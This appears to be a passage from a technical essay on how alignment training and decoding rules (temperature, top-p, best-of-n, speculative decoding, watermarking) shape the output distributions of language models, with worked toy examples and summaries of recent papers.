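| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

Decoding settings matter less for the aligned model in each pair. Yang and colleagues put the effect on aligned models at less than 10%, but the smaller Instruct model lost 12.5 percentage points under plain sampling, a slightly larger relative drop than the 70B base model's.

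The branching factor doesn't fully predict stability either. At the lower temperature, two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both had a branching factor of 1.23 on these questions. But the standard deviation of their accuracy with one answer per question was 27.1 for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger. A few uncertain tokens can decide the final answer while hardly affecting an average over the whole response.

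### Entropy in reasoning training

Reinforcement learning in which a checker assigns the rewards can further narrow the range of a model's outputs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes "entropy collapse", a steep fall in entropy during this kind of training, and finds that models with more severe collapse are also more poorly calibrated.

*PEAR* (2025) cites a finding by Cui and colleagues that entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that were already probable. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, giving an entropy of 0.50. One update of size 1 that rewards the common token raises its probability to 0.86 and lowers the entropy to 0.41. The same update for the rare token would raise the entropy to 0.69, but the model draws that token only a quarter as often. If only the common token leads to correct answers, the entropy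 keeps falling. If both lead to correct answers equally often, the updates cancel on average, but chance can still favour one token, and the reward does not correct this.

The remaining entropy is spread unevenly across tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds more of it at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks its own work. It proposes a training bonus for such tokens. Average entropy can therefore be low even when sampling still chooses between different approaches.

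### Similar answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 requests that have many acceptable answers, all from real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 50 responses to each request from every model, at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They then converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way.

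Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen returned the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Switching to min-p at temperature 2 reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

For scale, responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and a format. Using the original responses, they measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded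 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. The reported 61.2% is therefore about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This excess is substantial, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the responses formed two visible groups, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 responses, followed by a long list of rarer images. Most of the 11 other topics they tried produced more varied answers than time did.

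Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and if asked, they might do so nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues started to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The original study also does not establish whether the similarity comes from alignment, pretraining data or memorised text.

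### When the narrowing happens

A large part of the narrowing occurs during supervised fine-tuning, so rewards alone cannot explain it. In one open training pipeline, Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and that either DPO or PPO then lowered it only to 2.17. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 2, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect, 25.6% against 14.9%.

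Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment mainly teaches a model to begin in a certain style, for example with "Sure", and that the base model is already predictable after such an opening. To test this, they let the base Llama-3-70B write most of a response, but inserted a word from a small aligned model wherever the base model was unsure. Most insertions came early, and the branching factor fell quickly. This shows that a few words can be enough to narrow the output, although training may also narrow it in other ways. (Some fine-tuning losses, such as GEM, deliberately preserve more of the entropy.)

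### A target that is already narrow

For the part due to reinforcement learning, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself asks for little variety. Dividing the tilted probability of one response by that of another gives

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = πref(y₁|x)/πref(y₂|x) × exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β)

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every response that was possible under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability, and proves this for any finite set of options. The proof is correct, but a probability of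 10⁻⁴³ is effectively zero.

Small gaps in reward can also be meaningless. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models agreed less with people on responses that people considered about equally good. Training at a low β would make the model almost always choose the response with the higher score, even when the difference is arbitrary.

Under the formula, responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, so a correct answer that was rare at the start stays rare relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to return either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula would have preserved the initial ratio, so the learning process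 probably added to the collapse.

Their remedy, MARA, raises the rewards of rare good responses until all good responses have the same probability in the solution. In the drain example, suppose a reward of 1 or more counts as good. At β = 0.1, B, C and D would each get a third of the probability, whereas a model trained the ordinary way would return D almost every time. MARA restores variety among the responses that the reward model scores as good, which here include the toxic one.

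In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs returned the two numbers about equally often. On creative requests, the better version of MARA produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training, but it scored no better than GRPO on a measure of variety in meaning.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it. Its alternative divides each reward by the response's current probability, so that without a penalty the policy returns responses in proportion to their rewards. With the drain rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the policy would return B 17% of the time, C 33% and D 50%.

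### Preference collapse

Concentration can also erase a minority's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Maximising the reward alone makes the model always return the first response, an outcome the paper calls "preference collapse".

A KL penalty prevents complete collapse but rarely reproduces the 51 to 49 preference split. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04. If the reference model returns both responses equally often, the first response's share in the tilted distribution is 51% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. If the reference model returns the first response 90% of the time, its share at β = 1 is still 90%.

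Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with −log π(y|x), whose average is the entropy of the policy. The objective becomes E[r − log π], and its solution is

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′)), summed over all responses y′

For two responses, these are exactly the Bradley–Terry preference shares. They restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language, because an entropy bonus also favours nonsense strings. In their experiments, the method reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

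Matching makes sense when the output should represent a population, such as when a restaurant chain asks which dishes its customers would like. It makes less sense for advice. With the drain rewards, the matching policy would return D 64% of the time, and even with a correct reward it would give some people worse answers because some annotators preferred them.

### A taste for familiar text

The annotators may add to the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good but unusual text. Suppose this bias adds a bonus of a × log πref(y|x) to the true quality q(x,y). The tilted distribution then becomes

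π*(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x)^(1 + a/β) × exp(q(x,y)/β)

With a = β = 0.1, the exponent of πref is 2. If two responses are equally good and one was three times as common as the other before training, it becomes nine times as common after training. The bias thus sharpens the reference distribution much as power sampling does.

The guide presents verbalized sampling as a way around this. The user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each, and a program draws one from the list. The model generates these probabilities as text, so they need not match the probabilities the network assigns to those jokes.

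Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, it covered 89.8% of the possible answers after a plain request for all of them, and 84.3% when the request also asked for probabilities. It covered 68.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt and 68.1% with a similar prompt that didn't ask for probabilities.

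The benefit of rewording a request for a single answer is less clear. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of variation in the pooled responses more than tripled. The most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the added variation was probably in wording rather than ideas.

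### One right answer or many

When a question has one right answer, concentrating probability on a single answer often improves accuracy, because a calibrated model's most likely answer is right more often than a random sample. But repeated samples then no longer show the model's uncertainty. Suppose a calibrated model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.6 on each of many questions. If training raises that probability to 0.99, a user who asks ten times will usually see the same answer each time, although it is still wrong on 40% of these questions.

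Many requests aren't of this kind. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort short English requests from real users, and it classed about 26,000 as open-ended and 9,000 as closed. But not every open-ended request calls for variety. Someone with a blocked drain has several acceptable options but needs only one good answer, so always returning C would serve them well. Someone who asks for twenty metaphors about time, however, gains little if all twenty compare it to a river. If a thousand people each ask for one metaphor, they may all receive the same image without noticing.

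## How do deployed models decode, and does it match their training?

Users of the largest commercial models often can't choose the decoding rule, because the company fixes it. Developers of open models publish recommended settings, which anyone who runs the model can change. In both cases, the distribution that users sample from may differ from the one assumed in training.

### Fixed settings in commercial models

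According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, accepts no custom temperature or top-p value and returns no log-probabilities. The 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention sampling settings. Some earlier OpenAI models had similar limits. A user on the company's developer forum quotes an error message from GPT-5-nano, which accepted only the default temperature of 1 (*Temperature in GPT-5 models*). Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting custom temperature and top-p values when its reasoning was switched off. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can't be switched off.

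Anthropic restricted its models' sampling settings in steps. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, didn't allow requests to specify both temperature and top-p. From Opus 4.7 onwards, including Opus 5, any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error, and Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Sonnet 5 has the same restriction.

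Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that these parameters can return an error on Haiku 5.5. The notes also list five changes that can break code when it moves from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5. Sampling settings aren't among those changes, so the restriction probably still applies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three parameters.

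An intermediary service can also drop a request's sampling settings. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores sampling parameters for Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A program that sets the temperature to 0 gets the default sampling and no error message.

We can't infer a model's default settings from a ban on custom values. Temperature 1 gives plain sampling only if nothing else changes the probabilities. For older Claude models, AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default top-p of 0.999, which is close but not identical to plain sampling. If top-p removed 0.1% of the probability at every step, about 61% of the 500-token responses produced by plain sampling would still be possible.

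Without log-probabilities, outsiders can't calculate π(y|x). They can estimate the probability of a common answer by sending the same prompt many times, but a particular long text with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would almost never appear in the samples. They also can't run methods such as power sampling, which need the model's token probabilities.

### A watermark in the random numbers

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words are about equally suitable, a random number determines which one is chosen. The watermark replaces the usual random number generator with numbers computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone with the key can test whether a text fits the resulting pattern. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

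The blog post *Claude now watermarks its text* identifies the underlying procedure as tournament sampling. In a simplified version with one round, the decoder draws two candidates from the model's distribution, uses the key to score each possible token, and keeps the candidate with the higher score. For example, token a might have probability 0.8 and token b 0.2. If the key favours a, the decoder returns a unless both draws are b, so a's probability is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If the key favours b, the decoder returns a only when both draws are a, with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The average over the two cases is 0.8, a's original probability.

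An older type of watermark adds a bonus to the logits of a random half of the vocabulary, the "green list". With a bonus of 1, a's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.916 when a is on the list and falls to 0.595 when b is. The average is 0.756, so this method makes the distribution more even. Tournament sampling preserves the distribution on average over keys, although any one key still makes certain words more likely in a given context.

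Anthropic cites a Google DeepMind test as evidence that readers don't notice the watermark. DeepMind used it for part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. However, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that several older models may not reliably produce the watermark when a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k.

### Recommended settings for open models

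The model cards of open models, which are the descriptions published with the parameters, usually recommend sampling. These are some of the settings that developers recommended in 2025:

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | – |

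The Qwen3 card tells users not to use greedy decoding with reasoning, because it can lower performance and cause endless repetition. DeepSeek recommends keeping R1's temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for a similar reason. Google's Gemini 3 guide recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause loops or worse results on difficult maths and reasoning tasks. The repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2 is therefore still a practical concern for much stronger models.

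All of these settings except DeepSeek-V3.2's change the distribution considerably. If we apply the temperature first, Qwen3's reasoning settings turn the toy model's probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 into 0.56, 0.35, 0.09 and 0. Someone who runs Qwen3 as recommended therefore doesn't sample from the policy its network represents.

### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

A model may give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which means greedy decoding and should always produce the same response. Anthropic tells developers that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, leads the model to make a "best effort" to repeat its response, without a guarantee.

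One cause is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on the order of its terms. If we keep three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may then differ.

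A fixed program on the same hardware could still add the numbers in the same order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order changes with the number of user requests a server processes together, because the size of this batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. A user's response can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

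In the company's experiment, Qwen3-235B answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Later near-ties between candidate tokens split these groups further.

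The company rewrote the operations that depended on batch size so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 responses were then identical. The fix slows generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two corrected versions.

This variation differs from that of sampling. Sampling can pick a token with a probability of 5%, whereas rounding normally changes a greedy choice only when the leading tokens are almost tied. Greedy decoding can then produce several responses to the same prompt, but their frequencies depend on the server's load rather than on the model's probabilities.

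### Speculative decoding

Some changes to decoding do not alter the model's output distribution. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model proposes several tokens, which the large model checks in parallel. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) showed that this method can reproduce the large model's distribution exactly.

Let p(v) be the large model's probability for a token and q(v) the draft model's. The decoder accepts a proposed token with probability p(v)/q(v), or always if p(v) is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to p(v) − q(v), counting only tokens for which this difference is positive. With the toy model as the large model and an invented draft model, the probabilities are:

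| | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Drawn after a rejection | 0 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The last row is the toy model's own distribution. This works in general because the first contribution is the smaller of p and q, and the second is p minus the first.

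A bad draft model makes the procedure slower but doesn't change the result. Here the decoder accepts 82% of proposals. If that rate held at every step and the draft model proposed four tokens at a time, the large model would produce 3.5 tokens per pass on average instead of one. Leviathan and colleagues measured a two- to threefold speed-up on an 11-billion-parameter Google model for translation and summarisation.

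The guarantee covers whatever distribution p stands for. If the service uses a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the decoder has to apply them before the comparison, and the output then matches that altered distribution. Some faster variants accept any token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability, which changes the distribution.

### Training on samples from another distribution

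The decoding rule also matters during reinforcement learning, when it produces the responses for training. The basic formula, called the policy gradient, is

gradient of E[r] = E[r(x,y) × gradient of log π(y|x)]

where both averages are over responses drawn from π itself. If another distribution μ supplies the responses, the formula is correct only when each response has the weight π(y|x)/μ(y|x). Even these weights can't help with a response that μ never produces.

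Truncation can interfere with training, as the drain example shows. Suppose each answer is a single token and the reward of D, the dangerous one, is corrected from 3 to −3. Under plain sampling, a policy-gradient step changes each response's logit, on average, by its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With a top-p of 0.9, the decoder draws only A, B and C, so D gets no update.

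| | A | B | C | D (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| One step with plain sampling | 0.326 | 0.343 | 0.263 | 0.068 |
| One step with top-p 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.334 | 0.271 | 0.103 |

The penalty lowers D's probability by a third with plain sampling, but with truncated sampling D becomes slightly more likely, even though the reward model now rates it correctly. The three safe answers now total 0.897, just below the cutoff of 0.9, so top-p no longer excludes D. Further training would sample D and penalise it, but a developer who stopped training here would release a model that gives the dangerous answer in 10% of responses, even with the same top-p as in training.

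Truncation can also distort the weights in PPO and GRPO. These algorithms multiply each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. Suppose top-p removes 10% of the probability at a step. Each remaining token's sampling probability is then its full-vocabulary probability divided by 0.9. If the training program computes the current probability over the full vocabulary, the ratio starts at 0.9 although the model hasn't changed. Over 200 such tokens, the ratio for the whole response would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

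The DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report (2025) describes a remedy called Keep Sampling Mask. The system records which tokens survived truncation at each step, then applies the same mask to the model being trained and rescales its probabilities. The ratio's numerator and denominator then cover the same tokens, so it starts at 1. DeepSeek reports that combining top-p with this mask helped the model keep to one language during reinforcement learning.

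The mask corrects the comparison only between tokens that the decoder could have chosen. In the drain example, D's logit would still receive no update, because D has zero probability under the mask. This hardly matters for a nonsense token if the deployed system also truncates, but a rare harmful response could stay in the model and reappear when someone samples with a higher temperature or top-p.

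### Two engines, two policies

Even plain sampling may not draw from the policy being trained. Developers usually generate responses with software built for speed and compute gradients with different software. Both load the same parameters, but they round and add numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same text.

These differences grow with response length. If each token's log-probability differs by a random error of about 0.01, the total for a 1,000-token response typically differs by about 0.3, which changes the response's probability by a factor of about 1.4. If all the errors have the same sign, the total differs by about 10 and the probability changes by a factor of about 22,000.

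In *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) correct for the difference using the weight π/μ, where π is the training engine's probability and μ is the generating engine's. They cap the weight because a few very large values would make training unstable. The cap makes the correction less exact but reduces random fluctuations.

Other work reduces the difference itself. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of it to BF16, a number format that many developers use for training. Both BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits per number, but FP16 devotes three more of them to precision, so its steps are eight times finer. Using FP16 in both engines made training more stable and improved results across several algorithms. FP16 covers a smaller range of values, so the training program has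 to rescale very small gradients to keep them from becoming zero.

Thinking Machines Lab used its deterministic operations to remove the difference between the engines in a reinforcement learning run on maths problems. Without any correction, the reward collapsed partway through training. Importance weights prevented the collapse, although the KL divergence between the engines occasionally jumped. When both engines did identical calculations, the divergence stayed at zero and training was also stable. This was one small setup, so it shows that the mismatch can ruin a run but not how often it does.

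Rounding differences cause a further problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. A small difference can change which experts the model uses, and this suddenly changes the probabilities. DeepSeek's report describes a fix similar to the sampling mask, in which the system records the experts used during generation and makes the training engine use the same ones. DeepSeek considers this crucial for stable training.

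### Training for the decoder

The methods above are meant to make training and generation use the same distribution. When a developer deliberately changes the distribution after training, for example with best-of-n, training can account for that step.

If one policy always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, the first has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.9. But if the system draws four responses and returns the one with the highest reward, the second policy earns 3 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 2.28 on average, while the first still earns 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first policy because it maximises the average reward of a single response, even though the second is better for this system.

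Ignoring the decoder can also make optimisation stronger than intended. Takakura and colleagues describe soft best-of-n, which ideally multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/τ) and renormalises. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already multiplies by exp(r/β), so the exponents add. In the drain example with the original faulty rewards, training with β = 1 gives D a probability of 0.427. Applying soft best-of-n with τ = 1 to the trained model raises this to 0.749, the same as training with β = 0.5.

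Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed one of the first general methods for this problem in *InfAlign*. They measure how often the model's output after the decoding step beats that of the reference model. Their method replaces each reward with the response's rank among the reference model's responses, transforms the rank to suit the decoding step, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the transformation emphasises differences among the highest-ranked responses. They also cover the reverse case, in which an attacker draws many responses and keeps the most harmful, so training has to improve the worst of n. They report win rates up to 3–8% better than those of earlier methods.

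As Takakura and colleagues point out, InfAlign's training method works only for procedures like best-of-n, and only for a single reward and this measure of success. Their own method, non-linear GRPO, removes these limits. At each step it asks how much the reward after decoding would rise if a given response became slightly more likely, and uses the answer in place of the original reward. For best-of-n, this new reward is

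−∫ n C(t)ⁿ⁻¹ dt, from t = r(y) to the highest possible reward

where C(t) is the share of the current policy's responses with a reward of at most t. In practice, the algorithm estimates C from the group of responses that GRPO samples anyway.

For a group with one response at each of the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new rewards are:

| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward, n = 2 | −3.00 | −2.50 | −1.50 | 0 |
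| New reward, n = 4 | −2.25 | −2.19 | −1.69 | 0 |

With n = 4, the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1 hardly matters, because best-of-4 would rarely return a response with either score. Most of the training signal favours the highest-scoring response, which is D in the drain example.

Non-linear GRPO is mainly meant to prepare one model for users with conflicting wishes. Takakura and colleagues give an example in which a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other's is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. Maximising the average of the two rewards makes the model always return 0.5, which gives each user 0.75. Best-of-2 can't improve on this because all the responses are the same. The best policy for best-of-2 returns every number between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Each user then gets 0.83 on average by selecting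 the better of two responses according to their own reward, but only 0.67 from a single response.

Experiments with language models showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to serve two groups of users, one wanting 50-token responses and the other 150-token responses. Ordinary GRPO produced mostly medium-length responses that suited neither group, while non-linear GRPO produced both short and long ones that best-of-n could select from.

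A second experiment trained Alpaca 7B for helpfulness and harmlessness, with best-of-4 as the decoding step. A larger reward model scored the results, to reduce the risk of rewarding errors in the one used for training. With best-of-4, the new method gave better combinations of the two scores than ordinary training, which optimises the average directly, but it did no better without that step. Someone who downloads a model trained for a selection step and samples once per prompt therefore loses the benefit.

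## How close can selection and guidance at inference come to the optimum, and does it help?

Best-of-n can also replace reinforcement learning. It uses the reward to choose among finished responses and leaves the model unchanged. Guided decoding uses the reward during generation, making a token more likely if it tends to lead to a high-reward response. In theory, both can come close to the tilted distribution, the solution of the KL-regularised objective. But a method that is better at finding high rewards is also more likely to find responses that the reward model scores too highly.

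### The distribution of best-of-n

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model has a reward no higher than that of response y. The best of n draws stays at or below this reward only if all n do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability

πₙ(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F(y⁻)ⁿ

where y⁻ is the next response down in the ranking, and F(y⁻) is zero for the lowest response. In the drain example F is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for A to D. With n = 4, the probability of D, the dangerous answer, is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, which is the chance that at least one of the four candidates is D.

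To find out how far best-of-n moves from the reference model, imagine splitting each response into many equally unlikely variants and ranking the variants of the same response at random. Let u be a variant's position in the whole ranking, from 0 to 1. Under the reference model every position is equally likely, and the highest of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the two is

∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log u du = log n − (n − 1)/n

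because the second integral equals −1/n. Merging the variants back into the original responses can only lower the divergence, so this is an upper bound for any model.

For n = 4 the bound is 0.636, and the divergence in the drain example is 0.587. The bound grows slowly, to 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. In the drain example the divergence cannot exceed 2.30, its value when the system always returns D. When responses are long and each one is extremely rare, the bound is nearly exact unless many responses have the same reward. Each further unit of KL divergence then requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

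### How close it comes to the tilted distribution

The tilted distribution has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, so we can judge best-of-n by comparing the two at the same divergence. For best-of-4 in the drain example, the tilted distribution with the same divergence has β = 0.95.

| | A | B | C | D (unsafe) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
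| Best-of-4 | 0.026 | 0.214 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 2.08 |
| Tilted, same KL divergence | 0.076 | 0.163 | 0.312 | 0.449 | 2.13 |

Best-of-4 raises the average reward by 1.08, and the best possible increase is 1.13. Best-of-4 returns C more often and D less often than the optimal distribution does.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that a method with nearly the optimal reward must also have nearly the optimal distribution. If a method has the same KL divergence from the reference model as the tilted distribution but its reward is ε lower, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is ε/β. For best-of-4, this is 0.055/0.95, or about 0.06.

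Their main result is for long responses and assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and that a response's reward is the sum of fixed rewards for its tokens. For a response of m tokens and a KL budget of δ per token, they set n = exp(mδ). As m grows, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, approaches zero.

This result still allows a considerable difference between the two distributions, because a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens. The number of samples needed is impractical for long texts. In the paper's example with a three-token vocabulary, δ is 0.11 and a ten-token response needs only 3 samples, but 100 tokens would need about 60,000 and 500 tokens about 8 × 10²³. Real language models also don't draw tokens independently.

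Small simulations suggest that the best-of-n distribution can be close to the tilted distribution even without long responses. Yang and colleagues chose reference distributions and rewards at random and tried every n up to 1,000. The divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, and it stayed below 0.5 with fewer than ten.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the theorem to models whose next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that is a sum of local contributions. The extended result needs the same exponential number of samples and again concerns the divergence per token. A reward for the truth of a whole argument wouldn't normally be such a sum.

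They also work out when the two distributions are identical. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by nFⁿ⁻¹ when individual responses are very rare, and tilting multiplies it by a constant times exp(r/β). These are equal for every response only if

F = exp((r − b)/(β(n − 1)))

where b is the highest possible reward. The amount by which a random response falls short of the maximum must therefore follow an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is 1, for example, best-of-5 is exactly the tilted distribution with β = 0.25. When individual responses are very rare, other reward distributions give only an approximate match. A small set of responses can also match exactly, but only if the rewards fit the probabilities. For example, best-of-2 with two equally likely responses returns the better one 75% of the time, as tilting does when their rewards differ by 1.10β.

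Soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution under much weaker conditions. It picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove that, for any n, its output is no further from the reference model than the tilted distribution is. With β = 1, soft best-of-2 returns D 17% of the time, compared with 19% for ordinary best-of-2 and 43% for the tilted distribution. As n grows, the rate rises towards 43% for soft best-of-n and towards 100% for ordinary best-of-n.

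A developer can also monitor the shift from the reference model with a simple calculation: log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities for each group of candidates, averaged over many groups. This average is never below the true divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference model, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by at most log 2, or 0.69.

### The best possible trade-off in practice

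Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence and compared it with what real methods achieve. They prove that tilting raises the average reward by exactly

β × (KL(π*‖πref) + KL(πref‖π*))

In the drain example with β = 1, the two divergences are 0.536 and 0.548, and the average reward rises by their sum, from 1 to 2.084. Earlier work approximated the increase as a constant times the square root of the first divergence.

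A developer can estimate this limit without training the optimal policy by drawing responses from the reference model, weighting each by exp(r/β) and taking the weighted average of their rewards. About 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, but small values of β required more because a few high-reward responses then dominate the average.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Best-of-n, with n from 1 to 10,000, stayed on or near the theoretical limit at every divergence. PPO and GRPO achieved substantially lower reward at the same divergence, even with the best run from an extensive search over training settings.

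Part of the difference may arise because the methods have different tasks. Best-of-n generates n responses to each prompt and then chooses one, while reinforcement learning has to train one network to answer every prompt in a single attempt. Vojnovic and Yun showed that GRPO's ideal solution also isn't the tilted distribution. The comparison counts KL divergence but not computation, and best-of-10,000 requires far too much computation for ordinary use. It also measures success by the reward that the methods were optimising, so it can't show which method gives better answers.

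### Guiding every token

Best-of-n has to finish every response before it can reject any. Guided decoding tries to reach the same target while writing only one. For a partial response, define its value as

V(y₁…yₜ) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average covers all the ways in which plain sampling from the reference model could finish it. The tilted distribution then has the next-token probabilities

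π*(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) = πref(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) × exp((V(y₁…yₜ) − V(y₁…yₜ₋₁))/β)

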